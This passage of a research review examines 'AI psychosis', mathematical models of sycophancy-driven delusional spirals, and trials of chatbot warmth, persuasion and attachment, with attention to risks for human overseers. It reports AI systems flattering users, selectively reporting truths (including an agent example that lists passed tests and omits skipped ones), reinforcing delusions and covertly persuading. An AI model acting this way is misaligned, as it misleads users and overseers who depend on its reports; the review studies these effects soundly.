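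The main argument against a causal role is Sarma's suggestion that heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis. A person who sleeps little, withdraws from friends and suspects hidden meanings has the time and motive to question a chatbot all night. The high proportion of first episodes at Vanderbilt fits this explanation, but it also fits Sheffield's view that chatbots worsen psychosis in its early stages. In the same patient, the illness could lead to heavy use, which could then worsen the illness. A Canadian psychiatric clinician writing in Future of Good's *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ are emerging* says there is no evidence that AI causes psychosis outright, because psychotic disorders have many contributing causes, including genetic vulnerability.

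Those who suspect that chatbots help cause delusions point to people with no psychiatric history, such as Brooks, and to new psychosis like that of the patient described by Pierre and colleagues. These cases show that chatbots can feature in the delusions of people not already known to be psychotic, but they are weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, and a person can be vulnerable for years before anything reveals it. Even if chatbots do trigger psychosis, they may do so only in vulnerable people, which is how psychiatrists already think of strong drugs and bereavement.

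Chatbots may also help cause delusions in a way that older technologies did not. People had delusions about radio and television too, but few psychiatrists blamed the devices. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that a television is not talking to them, whereas a chatbot does reply and may agree with the delusion. Østergaard, who warned of the danger in a 2023 editorial, says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests the hypothesis.

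One way to test the early-symptom explanation would be to follow people at high risk of psychosis, record their chatbot use and sleep from the start, and see which changes first. If heavy use regularly came before the loss of sleep and the first odd beliefs, that explanation would be much weaker. Such a study would also need the chat logs, which Bergson and colleagues call for.

### The dispute over the name

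Torous calls "AI psychosis" a media label and objects that people now apply it whenever AI is involved, which makes any true catalyst cases harder to find. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, make the fullest case against the term. They criticise one published definition for being so broad that it would cover anxiety or insomnia that worsens after heavy chatbot use, even in someone who has not lost touch with reality. They also argue that the content of a delusion is weak evidence of which illness is behind it. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment, and the same could hold for a belief that a chatbot is divine. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* similarly describes the cases as familiar illness in a contemporary form, but acknowledges that chatbots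 make it easier for people to find support for their delusions.

Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, defend "AI-induced psychosis" as a working label. They say that "induced" is descriptive and makes no causal claim, but the word seems poorly chosen, since most readers will take it to mean "caused". "AI-associated delusion", the term that Augustin and colleagues prefer, at least leaves the cause open. Tong and colleagues' list of what their label might cover is more useful. It includes a psychotic illness whose delusions just happen to be about AI, psychosis that AI-related stress triggers in a vulnerable person, mania or depression with delusions about AI, and overvalued ideas (strongly held beliefs that fall short of psychosis) that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced. They concede that these conditions cannot be reliably distinguished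 using existing reports.

### What the figures imply for a healthy overseer

An overseer with no psychiatric illness probably has a low risk of developing a clinical delusion. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and if they often made healthy people psychotic, the Vanderbilt search should have found more than three cases in 40 months in which a chatbot was a possible catalyst, even with poor record-keeping. But this inference rests on patients and the general public, because none of the studies recorded whether anyone tested or rated AI for a living. The risk may be higher in some jobs. According to Torous, reports of harm often involve conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice. A tester might be assigned to have conversations that long.

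The figures don't cover milder distortion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users whose attention narrows around a chatbot, who withdraw from other people, or who go through unsettling "spiritual awakenings" that nobody would diagnose as mental illness. Nielsen and Osler propose that a person could undergo "existential drift", in which conversations with an agreeable AI preserve the feeling of living in a shared reality while the person's view of the world becomes increasingly private. Their account is philosophical, and they have not measured the effect. None of these experiences requires a delusion, so people could have them without appearing in a hospital's count.

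Milder effects could matter more for oversight. If OpenAI's 0.07% figure applied to the 12,000 contracted workers on whom Google may rely, about eight of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of those eight would be false alarms or would have been ill anyway. Eight raters could hardly shift a preference model trained on the choices of thousands, but a slight bias shared by most of the raters could, and psychiatrists would have no reason to record it.

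## Could constant agreement mislead even a careful reasoner?

Many raters can share a slight bias without being ill or careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot user who is an ideal Bayesian, someone who gives each belief a definite probability and revises it by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. This user weighs every message correctly, given what they assume about its source, and can still become certain of something false. The bot tends to back up whatever the user said last, without trying to convince them of anything.

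### One round of the conversation

The user is considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first gives each a 50% chance of being true. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time and says the opposite the other 30%.
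2. The bot privately draws two facts, which work like the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever report will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of its two facts at random.
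4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(answer | reply) ∝ P(reply | answer) × P(answer).

The first term on the right depends on how the user thinks the bot picks its replies. A naive user assumes the bot is always impartial (π = 0). A forewarned user knows the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer, even if the user later recovered. They chose these settings arbitrarily and report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern.

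### A user who trusts the bot

In the first version of the model, a sycophantic bot may invent facts. Naive users spiralled into false belief more often as the sycophancy rate rose, and even a rate of 0.1 caused measurably more spiralling than an impartial bot did. At a rate of 1, half of these users became certain of the false answer. A bot that is always sycophantic conveys nothing about the world, so the user's own early remarks determine which way the conversation goes.

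The researchers also tested a bot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often than the agreeable bot at every rate. With the model's settings, a bot that always invented facts at random would push a little under a quarter of naive users past the threshold within 100 rounds. The rest of the harm comes from the feedback between the user's opinions and the bot's replies.

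In the second version, the bot had to tell the truth but could choose which truths to tell. Spirals became less common but still occurred, and their rate still rose with sycophancy.

We can calculate from the paper's settings how true statements can lead a naive user to a false belief. A reply that favours the false answer is 1.5 times as likely if that answer is correct as if it is wrong (3/5 against 2/5), so the user multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. A reply that favours the true answer divides those odds by 1.5, so only the net count matters. A user who starts at 50% reaches 98.9% confidence in the false answer after a net eleven replies in its favour, and passes 99% after the twelfth.

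An impartial bot favours the false answer in 40% of its replies, whatever the user believes. Its users therefore drift towards the truth, and fewer than 1% of them ever reach the threshold. A truthful but fully sycophantic bot behaves differently depending on what the user says. If the user voices the false answer, the bot can support it unless both of its facts favour the truth, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user voices the true answer, the bot supplies a fact for the false one only when it has nothing else, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. For a user whose confidence in the false answer is *q*, the chance that the next reply favours it is

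0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 50% this comes to 40%, the same as for an impartial bot, so flattery makes no difference on average to an undecided user. But the figure rises with *q* and reaches 50% when *q* is about 71%. Beyond that point the user can expect to move further from the truth with each round, although every reply is true. An undecided user who hears three more replies for the false answer than for the true one is already past it, at 77%. By the same arithmetic, about 15% of naive users would pass 99% within 100 rounds. The feedback helps most of the others, because a user who leans the right way hears more support for the truth than an impartial bot would give.

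An overseer could encounter this kind of selective reporting in ordinary work. For example, a developer might say that some code looks finished, and the agent might reply by listing the tests that passed without mentioning the ones it skipped. The developer would have learned something true but would still be less informed than they think.

### A forewarned user

The forewarned user starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the answer together. Spirals were much rarer for these users than for naive ones at every rate, but they still occurred.

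When a bot could invent facts and its sycophancy rate was between 0.1 and 0.5, forewarned users spiralled more often than they did with an impartial bot. From 0.6 upwards, the rate of spirals fell because users could detect the sycophancy. They then stopped believing the bot, and their confidence stayed near 50%. This protects users from delusion, but an overseer who can no longer learn anything from a system's answers has to judge the system some other way.

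With a truthful bot, by contrast, spirals kept increasing with sycophancy and were measurably above the impartial baseline from a sycophancy rate of 0.2. Forewarned users were misled more by selected truths than by invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect, and the arithmetic supports this. A fully sycophantic bot that invents facts agrees with the user every time, which looks suspicious after a dozen rounds. A truthful one has to contradict the user in 36% of the rounds in which they voice the false answer, so it can easily pass for independent.

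A user who knew they were dealing with a truthful, fully sycophantic bot could correct for it. After voicing the false answer, they would expect agreement 64% of the time if they were wrong and 84% of the time if they were right. Agreement should therefore multiply their odds of being right by 1.3 instead of 1.5. Disagreement is rarer and more informative, so it should divide those odds by 2.25. People already give extra weight to objections from someone they know to be a flatterer.

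The paper's title is a little stronger than its result. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false premise, which causes most of the harm in the simulations. A Bayesian reasoner who starts at even odds and has correct assumptions about their source will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations. For the forewarned user, this limit holds on average across the sycophancy rates they considered possible, though the risk at a particular rate can be higher. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases in risk are small in some cases, but argue that small increases matter when a product has a billion users. There are far fewer overseers, so the more worrying case for them is not realising that a system is selecting what it tells them.

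Real people may do worse than the forewarned user, even after they become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks kept spiralling after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings help actual users.

### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that the user has no colleagues, books or search engine. This is probably its least realistic assumption for an overseer, and it is easy to relax. A bot that is impartial in half of its replies has the same effect as a fully sycophantic bot that supplies half of what the user hears, with an independent source supplying the rest. The table uses this equivalence to show how outside evidence moves the turning point, the level of confidence in the false answer above which a naive user can expect to drift further towards it.

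| Share of messages from an independent source | Turning point, truthful bot | Turning point, inventing bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 50% |
| 25% | 78% | 53% |
| 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 75% | none | 80% |

Outside evidence protects users well against a bot that tells only selected truths. Once it makes up more than about 58% of what the user hears, there is no turning point with such a bot, and only an unlucky run of facts can mislead the user. The share has to exceed about 83% to give the same protection against a bot that invents facts. An overseer who reads raw logs and talks to colleagues may be well protected by this measure. An overseer who relies on the agent's own summary of the logs has less outside evidence than it seems, and would gain little from a second summary by the same agent.

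Real chatbots are hard to place on this scale. Chandra and colleagues take a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70%, as an order of magnitude, from measurements by Fanous and colleagues. At those rates the turning point would be between about 80% and 92% for a truthful bot, and between 54% and 60% for one that makes things up. But the measurements were of something slightly different. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, while models gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7%. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that contemporary chatbots still show the behaviours that characterise such spirals.

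The model also gives all evidence the same weight, which does not fit Brooks's case. In the model, a user who has just passed 99% confidence drops only to 98.9% after one contrary message from an impartial source. Brooks gave up his theory after describing it to Gemini. For one reply to lower someone's confidence from 99% to below 50%, they would have to consider that reply more than 99 times as likely if the theory were false as if it were true.

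Another mathematical model allows for this kind of reversal. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat a belief as a point that moves continuously and tends to settle back towards a resting position. Sycophancy pushes it away again with a strength *a*, the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. In the simplest case, with no prior lean either way, the change in belief *H* over time is

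d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*,

where *r* is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views without the assistant. If *a* is less than 2*r*, the belief returns to neutral. Above that threshold, neutrality is unstable and the user settles into one of two firm convictions. Outside evidence adds a further push, and if it is strong and genuine enough it can move a user out of the false conviction. The harder case is again an assistant that picks only the genuine facts that suit the user, because its evidence then pushes in the same direction as its flattery.

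Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equation to any data, so it shows what could happen but not how often. They also disagree with Chandra and colleagues about whether a user must like flattery to be misled. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, a user who is indifferent to flattery is safe, because the feedback is multiplied by zero. In Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model, the naive user has no liking for flattery and is misled anyway.

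How users choose which view to voice matters as much as what they hear. Chandra and colleagues assume that people voice each view in proportion to their confidence, but many people would state whichever view they think more likely. With a truthful but fully sycophantic bot, this habit lowers the turning point from 71% to 50%, because a user who leans even slightly towards the false answer voices it every time. If the user instead argues each side equally often, whatever they believe, the chance that a reply supports the false answer is the average of 64% and 16%, or 40%, and the bot becomes as informative as an impartial source. Arguing both sides doesn't help with a bot that invents its facts, because such a bot would support both equally and give no information about either.

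The model does not include sleep, loneliness or affection for the chatbot, and its user never gets tired of checking. It also carries no memory of one user over to the next, so replacing the person resets the belief to 50%.

### Simulated users and real transcripts

Dohnány and colleagues used language models instead of equations to test the idea of a feedback loop. In their simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

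Across 300 conversations, paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other's reply. A one-point rise in the user's paranoia score was associated with a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's next message, and a one-point rise in the chatbot's score with a 0.37-point rise in the user's next message. The analysis controlled for each speaker's own previous score, the pairing of personas and the stage of the conversation.

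These results cannot substitute for human data. The same model played the user, the chatbot and the judge, so one quirk of GPT-4o-mini could appear in all three roles. The researchers had instructed the simulated user to act paranoid, and language models readily adapt to the text they are given, the same tendency that makes chatbots mirror their users. A person might have got bored, changed the subject or asked a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation reveals little about human thinking. It is better evidence of how GPT-4o-mini responds to a paranoid user.

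In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same loop in real conversations, using the logs of the 19 users Moore and colleagues had studied. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot echoed the user without affecting them.

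In the logs, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. The largest accumulated influence, which the Bayesian model leaves out, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average it roughly tripled the odds that the next chatbot message would endorse a delusion, while no other influence raised the odds by more than about half. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the bot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so a user who wavers immediately hears the other side. A real chatbot may keep defending what it said before, as ChatGPT did at first when Brooks confronted it. The Bayesian model could therefore understate how hard it is to get out of a spiral.

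Mehta and colleagues do not call this proof of causation. They show that earlier chatbot messages help predict later user messages, but something else, such as a worsening illness, could drive both. The labels also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

### Do people reason this way?

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar prediction on 557 people. They first showed mathematically that when an AI system draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, each Bayesian user becomes more confident, but the population gets no closer to the truth on average. Participants then looked for the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with GPT-5.1 supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A reply of 8-10-12 confirms the narrow guess and also satisfies the real rule,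 so the experiment is close to a test of selected truths on people.

| What GPT-5.1 was told to do | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Give random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the task, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

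People using the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those using one instructed to confirm their guesses. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was statistically significant for people's confidence, but not for whether they found the rule. Another group used a version that praised them warmly but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% found the rule. So the choice of examples may matter more than praise. The task had only three rounds and took most people about five minutes. It shows that unrepresentative examples can mislead people quickly, but not that the effect builds up over months.

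*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, on subjects such as investments, charitable giving and forecasting. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or to nobody, and then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, and brought the choices of people who had leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers beforehand what they expected, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

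When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but the chatbot still did not push people further apart than having no chat. They suggest that people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side, so one neglected objection can outweigh several familiar points. They also find that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, in line with the number experiment.

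These results are compatible with the Bayesian model if the model is read strictly. One short chat about an unfamiliar decision resembles the model's first rounds, in which a truthful flatterer is about as informative as an impartial source. Spirals need a user who already leans strongly toward one answer and returns to the same question many times, which the experiment did not test. A rater who moves between unrelated prompts is more like these participants than like Brooks, while the user in the model is closer to a tester who spends days asking one system about its own motives.

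Two of their other findings bear on whether judgment erodes slowly. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than other participants did. If regular exposure made people easier to flatter, one would expect the opposite. But these people had chosen to use AI, and nobody measured them before they started, so they may already have differed from the others. Less reassuringly, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always significant, and it left them more certain that they had decided well.

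## What do experiments lasting weeks show about ordinary users?

The experiments on sycophancy described so far lasted minutes, but the worry is that overseers' judgment erodes over months. A few research teams have had people talk to a chatbot every day for three to five weeks. The participants were volunteers with no responsibility for the system, and the teams mostly measured feelings such as attachment and loneliness. Larger experiments on single conversations give better evidence about effects on belief.

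### How Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth

The largest of the longer studies is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers ran two trials with 3,534 British adults to study the effects of a chatbot that behaves as if it were seeking a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing emotion, claiming life experience and taking an interest in the user.

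They could have told the model in words to be warm, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. Instead they changed its internal processing. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers collected pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and used them to train a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. If *a* stands for the model's numbers at that layer and *v* for the vector, the steered model works with

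*a* + λ*v*,

where λ sets the dose. The trials used five doses from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined each person's dose, whether they discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

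The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, doses slightly outside the range used in the trials. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be due to flattery.

### What changed over four weeks

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Warmth made no significant difference to how helpful people found the chatbot at any stage. This suggests that people can enjoy a chatbot's company without overrating its usefulness, which is mildly reassuring about raters. But each participant judged only one version, whereas raters often compare two answers side by side.

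Attachment did not fade in the same way. In weekly surveys, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all groups, and a little faster among users of the warm versions. Most of the growth came in the final week, so it may reflect the approaching loss of the chatbot more than attachment that deepened steadily over the month. People felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, especially by the warm versions.

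Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. But they sorted people into four groups only by whether each of two trends went up or down, and chance alone could put about a quarter of people in each group. In the more informative randomised comparison, about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

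At the end of the trial, participants could spend unpaid extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, but they left people about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

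The topic mattered more than warmth for reliance. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. A conversation about one's job produces more usable advice than a debate about policy, so some gap is expected, but this doesn't explain why it widened. The chatbot's memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it.

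A month of warmth from an AI had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, and the political group had improved.

The findings on consciousness are the most directly relevant to oversight, because they concern what people believe about the system itself. Users of the warm versions rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious, though most participants still thought it was not. A single session had no significant effect on belief that AI really is conscious, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change takes repeated contact. However, they questioned the daily users straight after the last conversation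 and the single-session users after a month without any conversations, so one session might have had an effect that wore off.

Warm versions of the chatbot moved people 14 points towards seeing it as a friend instead of a tool, one of the largest effects in the study. The shift was already present in the first weekly survey and did not grow after that. If overseers react similarly, some changes in how they see a system could happen in the first days of an assignment.

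### Three other trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compares Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with word games. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez et al., 2025), a team of mostly Microsoft researchers asked people to use one of four commercial chatbots for emotional support.

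| | Warmth trial (daily use) | MIT and OpenAI | Replika | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,996 | 981 | 183, of whom 155 finished | 149 |
| Length | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Time per day | 5–10 minutes | about 5 minutes on average | at least 10 minutes | at least 10 minutes |
| Compared with | Colder versions of the same chatbot | Other voices and topics | Word games | Usual use of AI and the internet |
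| Group without a chatbot | No | No | Yes | Not strictly |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month than people who used it less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led people to talk longer.

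The March 2025 version of the paper also reported that people who used the voice versions ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This result is doubtful because the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voice versions had increased, and such an adjustment can create differences that are not real. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as having found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

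The Replika trial has the cleanest control group and produced mostly null results. Three weeks of daily conversation had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The chatbot users wanted company and support more than the control group, who played word games, after one week and after two, but not at the end. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly positive, but their social health scores did not change accordingly. Psychologically vulnerable participants did not report larger effects than the rest.

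Guingrich and Graziano also followed up with participants four weeks later. Of the people assigned to word games, 62% had continued to play after the study, while only 22% of the chatbot group had continued to chat. This is good evidence that most people who try companion chatbots don't get hooked on them. With 155 people, though, the trial could easily have missed small effects, and it provides little evidence about the rare user who becomes intensely attached.

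In the Microsoft study, by contrast, reported attachment rose by 33 percentage points among the people asked to use a chatbot. However, the researchers had suggested, among other activities, trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with it. They had also deliberately recruited lonely people, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, dependency did not rise along with attachment.

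### One flattering conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

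The researchers then had 800 people recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it for eight turns with one of two chatbots. One was sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was not. Afterwards, the people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts that strangers had described online, produced larger effects in the same direction.

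Neither the reply's tone (friendly or machine-like) nor whether people believed it came from a human or an AI made a significant difference to these judgments. Together with the results on attachment, this suggests that a warm tone may matter more for whether people bond with a chatbot, and agreement more for how well they judge. In a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or their point of view. This may help explain the effect of agreement, since the chatbot could mislead by omission, like the truthful flatterer in the Bayesian model.

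Each experiment compared two chatbots, and neither included people who got no advice. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers asked about intentions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether participants actually apologised.

The more worrying result for raters is that people preferred the chatbot that did them a disservice. They trusted it more, were more willing to return to it and, according to the preprint, rated its answers 9% higher in quality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found something similar for everyday tasks, with participants rating an objective chatbot lower for respect and satisfaction than an ordinary or a flattering one. But their confidence rose by about the same amount on average with all three, so flattery does not always make people surer of themselves than an ordinary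 chatbot does. The objective chatbot was more likely to lower a person's confidence, as good advice sometimes should.

### Persuasion and how fast it fades

Sycophantic chatbots strengthen views people already hold, but models told to change people's minds can also succeed. In December 2025 Gausen described a study of 77,000 people in which leading models shifted opinions by 12 to 16 percentage points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

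Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. AI systems moved opinions further than every group of humans, including the debaters, whom they beat by nearly 5 points. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but making the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person closed it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so the AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it provides.

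Participants were bad at telling whether the information was true. They were about as likely to feel lied to whether a persuader made many false claims or few, and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is relevant to an overseer who reads long, confident reports from an AI agent, although an overseer can look things up and these participants had little reason to.

The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. In this group, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

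So a single conversation still has a small effect most of a year later. An overseer would have another conversation the next day, and these experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Whether effects last may also depend on the topic. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach while following hidden instructions to push people away from their first moral rating.

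Measuring opinions may also miss part of the AI's influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI's effect on what people thought was uncorrelated with its effect on what they did. An AI could in principle talk an overseer into approving something without convincing them it was safe, and a survey of beliefs would not reveal this.

### When AI corrects a false belief

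The same persuasive power can bring people closer to the truth. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and a model turned the description into a single statement. Participants rated their statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after discussing it with an AI that argued against it.

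In the second of two experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points in the control group, who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the control group. People who considered the theory important to their view of the world also changed their minds, as did people whose friends and relatives shared it.

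The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

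Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. People seem to have responded mainly to relevant evidence and not to have needed a friendly or apparently neutral partner, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. People who trusted AI more were somewhat easier to persuade, but people with little trust in it changed their minds too.

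This is strong evidence against the view that talking to AI generally makes people's beliefs worse. It also fits badly with the idea that people simply defer to machines, because if they did, an AI that merely insisted the theory was false should have done better. The main limitation is that Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the conversation, when the effects of political persuasion are also largest.

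However, AI may correct and deceive people through much the same process. Information persuaded people in both sets of experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could not reliably tell true claims from false ones. The conspiracy believers benefited because the researchers had told the AI to argue against them, which a sycophantic system would be less likely to do without such instructions. Telling people about the AI's aim did not clearly weaken its influence, so AI may still be able to correct conspiracy theories when people know its aim, but a warning may not protect an overseer.

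### Attachment, belief and accuracy

The longer trials support attachment more than any other possible harm. The warmth trial shows that a chatbot's manner can cause modest attachment within a month. The Replika trial gives reason to doubt that attachment usually changes how people live. Neither team tested whether attached people become worse judges of the chatbot, for example by overlooking its mistakes.

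The longer trials have produced much less evidence about belief. The best result so far is the shift in views about consciousness, and it concerns a question with no agreed answer. Kirk and colleagues also had their chatbot try every week to change people's moral judgments and persuade them to give part of a bonus to charity. The results, which they are reporting separately, should show whether weeks of contact make people easier to influence, the most important open question in this research.

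Few experiments lasting weeks have studied accuracy. Kirk and colleagues collected some measures of competence at the start and end of the month, but did not include them in their main results. The experiments whose tasks had right answers took place in one sitting, and Batista and Griffiths reached a different conclusion from Conlon and Schwardmann about whether an ordinary chatbot helps. Findings on the effect of reducing sycophancy are more consistent. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices on problem-solving tasks and found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic version did.

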